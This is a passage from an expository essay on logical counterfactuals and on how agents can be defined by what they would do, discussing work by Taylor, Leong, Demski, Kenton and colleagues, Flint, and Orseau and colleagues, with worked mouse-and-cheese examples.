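- TakeTen turns Start into End and $10.

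The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to as much money as possible, then carries out the proof as a plan. It can use either rule but not both, because there is only one Start. We therefore can't express in the logic both what happens if the agent takes $5 and what happens if it takes $10 at once. But we can see from the rules that either proof is possible. Taylor suggested that the logic describes the world, in which only one thing happens, while the rules for building proofs belong to the agent's map, which allows more possibilities.

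She then gave the agent a program, M. Taking a bill produces a token that records which bill the agent took, and another rule turns the token into the fact that M returns that action. The agent can therefore use the assumption that M is its code only after acting, so it can't use it to rule out either bill beforehand.

This is a precise account of how an agent can have one fixed program and two open options. But Taylor noted that it wouldn't work if M had to return an answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run M and learn its action in advance. Many real programs have deadlines. One reader also doubted that linear logic contributed much, since the model handles spurious proofs in much the same way as earlier proposals. Taylor thought linear logic at least made the earlier method easier to justify, and she had become more worried about policy-dependent source code,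 which needs a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

### Counterfactuals and limited knowledge

Chris Leong had argued in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018) that logical counterfactuals depend on what an agent knows more than on the physical state of the world. In his example, two players each choose A or B. Both get 10 if they both choose A, and otherwise both get nothing. Player 1 is going to choose A. Somebody tells Player 2 one of two things:

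- Player 2 will inevitably make the same choice as Player 1.
- Player 1 will definitely choose A.

Either way, Player 2 chooses A, so both statements are true. But they lead Player 2 to different counterfactuals. After hearing the first, she thinks that if she chose B, Player 1 would choose B too. After hearing the second, she thinks that Player 1 would still choose A. The two cases differ only in what she hears. If she heard both statements, only one choice would be consistent with them, and Leong thought that counterfactuals would then be unnecessary.

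The example depends on what "inevitably" means. If the first statement means only that the choices will in fact match, it is true even when Player 1 just likes the letter A, and it gives Player 2 no reason to think that Player 1 would have switched if she had. If it means that the choices would have matched whatever she did, it is already a counterfactual, and something such as a shared program presumably has to make it true. Leong shows that Player 2's information affects which possibilities she should consider, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing further for her to be right or wrong about.

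A commenter on Leong's post gave a better reason to focus on knowledge instead of determinism. The Game of Life is a deterministic toy world of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and it can contain computers. One of those computers could even store an exact, compressed description of the whole world, including itself. We would still want to know how that computer should make decisions. Since it would have all the facts, its limits would come from what it can work out from them.

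Leong returned to the subject in 2022 and blamed the confusion on an "ontological shift", a change in our basic picture of what exists. In our everyday picture, several choices are really available and the best choice is the best of these, but in the deterministic picture only one is available. We then look for something in the deterministic picture that corresponds to "the best possible choice", and it isn't surprising that nothing matches exactly.

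In Newcomb's problem, we want the past to be the same for both choices so that we can compare them fairly, but we also want the contents of the box to match the choice so that the oracle stays accurate. We could have both if several choices were really available and no oracle could predict them, but not in a deterministic world with an accurate oracle. Leong had once thought that accuracy should take priority because it is part of the problem's definition. He no longer thought this reason was enough, and hoped to learn more by asking why evolution gave us both instincts.

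One reader thought that much of the puzzle disappears if we treat options as stories. An agent thinks "I could take the candy", then "I could take the cake", and then takes the candy. Each thought is a real event at its own time, so the thoughts don't conflict. In the same way, McCarthy's richer John can contain a calculation about a poorer John. Leong replied that we still need to know what the stories should contain.

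He had also come to suspect that counterfactuals are circular, because we can't explain them without using them, and offered $1,000 for work on the question. A winning entry by the forum member tailcalled, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), separates counterfactuals about decisions from the rest. If I ask what would happen if I chose something, the answer is often what I should expect on learning that I chose it. Most other counterfactuals don't work like this, because two things can occur together without either causing the other. If tailcalled is right, an account of counterfactuals that works for an agent making a decision may be of little use for Wentworth's resistor.

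### Later proposals

*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* describes a problem with translating an imagined situation into a physical one. We imagine in terms of a few concepts, such as "the parents refuse", and change one while keeping the others. But every physical arrangement that fits the new description may also include changes we didn't want. One reader found it less confusing to talk about possible worlds. Another asked how we can tell which imagined worlds are possible without relying on the same intuitions.

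Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, uses science to choose the arrangement. We rewind the universe to a time when the "if" part had a reasonable probability, and then ask how probable the "then" part is, given that the "if" part comes true. How far back we go depends on how the system develops. For the parents, this might be the evening before, when they were still arguing about whether to pay. The method needs no miracles. In a deterministic world, however, a complete description of that evening already implies that they pay, so the probabilities must come from a science that leaves out some of the detail. The counterfactual therefore depends on a level of description, as Wentworth's causal models do.

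Demski's *coherent care* (2026) treats a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure, calls it whenever the agent has to choose, and returns a history of the world and a score. We can then compare procedures by putting in different ones, much as FactorialCode compared circuits by changing their descriptions. Demski wants the agent's beliefs to match what happens when we put its procedure into the problem. But a deterministic agent with accurate beliefs about itself gives every action it won't take a probability of zero, and Jeffrey's formula can't evaluate those actions. Demski mentions several possible repairs but doesn't settle on one.

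Demski also considers someone who studies agents as they occur in nature and can't swap their decision procedures: "You just observe the agent as it is." This observer can still notice that an agent's parts serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Demski concludes that good advice shouldn't set an agent's decisions against one another. But it is hard to explain how the shark's skin helps without the counterfactual that a shark with rougher skin would swim more slowly.

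## Defining an agent by what it would do, 2018 to 2026

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit qualifies, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may stop the water as well as a purpose-built device, but it isn't an agent under this definition, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider and let the water past.

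The counterfactuals in this definition are mainly about what the same firm would do if its customers were different, not about actions it didn't take. The customers are an input to the firm, so this is much like Taylor asking what a program returns on the input "tails". Nobody has to suppose that a deterministic firm does something its own workings rule out.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an experimental procedure, which they illustrate with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, 30%. Changing the ice or the cheese can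 reverse this:

| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

An ordinary causal graph of this set-up has two arrows, one from the mouse's choice to its position and one from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" for each of the three variables, which describes how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's rule for choosing. Pushing the mouse to the left on a single run doesn't change its rule, but changing the ice on every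 run and letting the mouse learn from repeated trials may change the rule too.

The procedure for finding agents then goes like this:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Do this for every pair, mechanisms included. For the mouse, this adds arrows from the ice and from the cheese's location to the rule for choosing.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, remove whatever lies downstream of the variable it starts from. If the mouse were equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stood, it would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so that arrow survives.
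3. Remove the effects of the choice itself, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses. Its rule should then stop responding to the cheese's location.
4. If an arrow survives step 2 and disappears in step 3, it runs from a goal to a decision.

The procedure correctly identifies the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the mouse's goal. Step 3 is there to exclude something like a toy mouse whose steering is wired to the cheese dispenser. The toy also turns towards the cheese, but it would still turn even if its steering made no difference to where it went.

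Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under assumptions, some of them strong. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way. Without the rule about ties, a mouse whose choices no longer mattered might switch sides arbitrarily and still seem to be responding to the cheese. The procedure also fails when two agents share a goal. For example, it counts a person and a robot trying to help that person as a single agent.

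We can run all these experiments on a real mouse, and their results are then actual events in similar set-ups, as Shmi wanted. But step 1 includes setting the mouse's choice by hand to see where it ends up, which is McCarthy and Hayes's cut again. And nobody runs such experiments on most of the things we call agents. Nobody will test the parents in the ransom game, for example, who qualify as agents because they would refuse to pay if they knew that the kidnapper would release the child anyway.

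By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, a program trained by rewards is generally not an agent once its training has stopped, although the training process is. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. It also means that whether something counts as an agent can depend on what engineers would have done years ago. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency in AI systems on the same criterion.

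### Returning after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) considers a physical system as a whole, without first dividing it into an agent and its surroundings. Flint calls a system optimising if it tends to move from any of a large set of starting states into a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. If we seal a team of builders in a chamber with materials and a blueprint, they will build a house, and if we remove a wall, they will put up another. A tree also qualifies, because it keeps growing after we cut off a branch. Billiard balls don't, because if we move one while they are rolling, they come to rest somewhere else.

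"Despite disturbances" is a counterfactual unless disturbances actually occur. Suppose one marble has always lain at the bottom of a bowl and another on a level table, and nobody has ever touched either. Only the marble in the bowl is part of an optimising system, but the two behave differently only in what they would do if we pushed them. For trees in general we have actual evidence, because wind and deer have broken branches off many of them. But Flint's definition also covers disturbances that a particular tree never suffers and starting states it was never in.

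One of Flint's examples shows how easily we can be wrong about untried cases. A short program estimates the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. Flint says that the initial guess can be any number, and that the program will still find the answer if we overwrite its estimate halfway through. This is true if we start at 1 and change the estimate to 3, but someone who only started the program at 1 would not discover that other guesses fail. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, and from 0 it stops immediately. From 30, with Flint's step size, each adjustment overshoots by more than the last and the estimate grows without limit.

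Counterfactuals about disturbances are much easier to interpret than ones about untaken actions. A disturbance replaces one state of the system with another, and the same laws determine what happens next. We don't need to say how the new state came about, so we don't have to choose between a miracle and a different past. Flint hoped to avoid the trouble that Demski and Garrabrant's agents have with actions they won't take. The definition does avoid it, but only because it doesn't cover how agents choose. One reader who liked the definition acknowledged that it still relies on counterfactuals.

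Flint's definition also includes many things that nobody would call agents, such as a valley with a ball rolling into it. Kenton and colleagues object that it doesn't tell us which part of an optimising system is the agent. Flint suggests that there may be no such part. He compares looking for one in a tree to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. But he distinguishes the ball from a robot that carries a vase to a particular spot. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it carry the vase somewhere else, while a microscopic change to the ball and the valley generally wouldn't give the ball a new destination. This test is counterfactual too, since it depends on what the robot would do if its memory were different.

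Vladimir Nesov, who devised the chicken rule, goes further and treats an agent as a collection of behaviours in different possible situations, so that a description is incomplete if it leaves out the behaviours that never occur. He compares this to an organism in which every cell carries a plan of the whole body, because what an agent actually does strongly suggests what it would do elsewhere. He adds that several of these behaviours can affect the same real event if somebody predicts the agent by working out what it would do in various situations. In Demski and Garrabrant's job interview, for example, an applicant who never steals anything may still be turned down because the interviewer predicts that they would.

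But the interviewer reads the code, which is part of the actual world. A reductive account can say that the applicant lost the job because of the code, and that the thefts are the code's outputs for inputs it never receives. Nesov's view seems compatible with this, and he says it adds essentially nothing new to decision theory. Game theorists already describe players in much the same way, by strategies that include moves for situations the game never reaches.

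### Scoring a record of behaviour

Other definitions try to work from what a system actually does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can describe the same thing mechanically or in terms of beliefs and desires. We predict a falling stone better with Newton's laws than by saying that it wants to reach the ground, because the desire doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. (Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a different result here. Once its training is over, the network would play the same moves even if we changed the rules so that the loser won.)

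To compare the descriptions, an observer records the system's inputs and outputs. A mechanical hypothesis is a function that gives the probability of each output after any history. A goal-seeking hypothesis consists of a goal and a model of the environment, and it predicts that the system will usually take the best action for that goal. The observer starts by giving each type of hypothesis a probability of one half, and then applies Bayes' rule:

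P(agent) = G / (G + M),

where G is the average probability that the goal-seeking hypotheses gave to the recorded outputs, and M is the same for the mechanical ones.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. Under the mechanical hypotheses, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and what was in front of it. Under the goal-seeking hypotheses, it was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the mechanical description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the goal-seeking description by about 940 to one. They also favoured the goal-seeking description, by about 98,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that could have taken 36. A system can therefore count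 as an agent even if it pursues its goal quite inefficiently.

Kenton and colleagues object that a system with only a few possible behaviours already has a short mechanical description, so describing it by a goal can't be much shorter. They also object that because the method considers only what the system does, it may count things like the rock in the pipe as agents when their behaviour is optimal by accident.

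### Two mice with the same history

A version of the mouse example without the ice makes the second objection more precise. Suppose the cheese is on the right ten times in a row. A real mouse goes right each time to get it, and so does a clockwork mouse, because it can't turn left. Their recorded histories are identical, but only the real mouse would go left if the cheese were on the left.

We can score them with Orseau and colleagues' formulas. Suppose the cheese is the only possible goal, and the mechanical description lets the mouse's move depend on which side the cheese is on. Neither description fixes the mouse's error rate in advance, so we treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Ten moves to the right then have a probability of 1/11 under both descriptions. Now suppose the cheese is on the left for the next ten runs, and only the real mouse follows it.

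| Mouse and record | Probability on the goal-seeking description | Probability on the mechanical description | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mouse, after 10 runs | 1/11 | 1/11 | 50% |
| Real mouse, after 20 runs | 1/21 | 1/121 | 85% |
| Clockwork mouse, after 20 runs | 1/3,879,876 | 1/121 | 0.003% |

The method works well once the cheese moves, although the real mouse's 85% after twenty perfect runs supports the complaint about systems with few behaviours. But if the cheese never moves, the two mice will always get the same score, as they would under any other definition that uses only recorded behaviour. Such a definition also can't distinguish a thermostat from a jammed heater that happens to suit the weather. If we think only one of each pair pursues a goal, we can't define pursuing a goal by what the system has done.

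Orseau and colleagues' method does use counterfactuals in its hypotheses. A mechanical hypothesis gives outputs for histories that never occur, and a goal-seeking one identifies the best action by comparing it with all the others. But only predictions about the actual record affect the likelihood. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions about the record fit it equally well, even if they disagree everywhere else, so only the prior can favour one over the other. In the most general version of the method, the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its description. An observer can therefore use counterfactuals to summarise a record without claiming that any of them is true.

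Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. This position is consistent, and it is enough if being an agent is just a matter of being usefully described as one, but it leaves open whether the clockwork mouse is actually pursuing the cheese.

We could also tell the mice apart by opening them up. Although they behaved identically, their insides differ, since in a deterministic world two systems with the same insides would respond to the same inputs in the same way. The difference between the mice is therefore a present physical fact. But to see from the gears that the clockwork mouse isn't after the cheese, we have to work out what the gears would do if the cheese were on the left, which means applying the laws of nature to a situation that never arises.

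One way to identify goal-directed neural networks without asking what they would do is to train a classifier on their internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a classifier by Xu and Rivera that learned to distinguish networks trained on sparse feedback from networks trained on dense feedback, on the theory that sparse feedback makes a network goal-directed. Applying the classifier requires only a network's actual internal states, but we would need another test of goal-directedness to check the theory.

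### Frames of reference

Even an observer who can run experiments has to make choices. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize, among others, the measure in MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores how well we can predict a variable in a causal model by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. If there is no cheese in a grid, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse scores zero whether it loves cheese or hates it. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask which goal the mouse has when there is cheese. For example, does it want this piece or any piece, and would it still come if it could only eat the cheese later?

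These are questions about what the mouse would do in other set-ups, and we could answer any one of them by experiment. We couldn't answer all of them, because we can always divide a goal more finely. This is a good argument that no finite set of tests identifies a single goal, but a much weaker argument that the result of each test depends on the observer's interpretation.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. It defines an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer. We can count a stick as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to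 20 degrees has that goal. A fixed rule for choosing actions is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

In discussing the source of an action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who had used a thermometer to show that what counts as a decision depends on which variables a model includes. A designer draws a blueprint, somebody builds a thermometer from it, and the readings are correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits the readings instead, the blueprint is still a decision, but its goal is the thermometer.

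The three models use different labels, but their predictions don't conflict for any experiment. Someone who uses the smallest model can agree that the designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. The frame determines which counterfactuals we ask about, but the world can still determine whether they are true. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of their claim, and they suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain.

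*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows how one frame can be better than another. It considers a learning program with two parts, a critic that tries to predict rewards accurately and an actor that chooses the actions the critic rates most highly. Neither part is trying to get rewards, but we can describe the whole program as one agent that is. The paper defends this description as a valid abstraction, meaning roughly that it preserves the causal relationships in the more detailed model. A grouping that didn't preserve those relationships would be a mistake.

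They also address the problem that a loose definition makes everything an agent, including rocks and broken thermostats, because anything behaves optimally if its goal is one that every outcome satisfies equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would follow different rules in two different settings of its surroundings. The real mouse passes this test, but the clockwork mouse fails. At most one of the two settings is actual at any one time, so the condition that excludes the clockwork mouse is either a counterfactual or a report of what happened on another occasion.

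Some recent work makes the definition depend on the observer's choices. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), the experimenter specifies the boundary between agent and environment, the scale, and the time horizon before intervening on either side. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to approaches that model agents from outside, including Kenton and colleagues', because their results may vary with the observer. But it doubts that physical determinism can fully explain what agents do, and suggests that their behaviour need not follow laws at a single level, a position that few people who want a reductive account will accept.

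*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) brings back the counterfactuals about untaken actions that Kenton and colleagues' definition mostly avoids. It measures agency by how much an agent's choice among feasible actions would change what happens outside the agent. A system with only one feasible action scores zero, however active it is. On a complete description of the world, every deterministic agent has only one feasible action and so scores zero. It can score higher only if "feasible" ignores some of what determines its choice.
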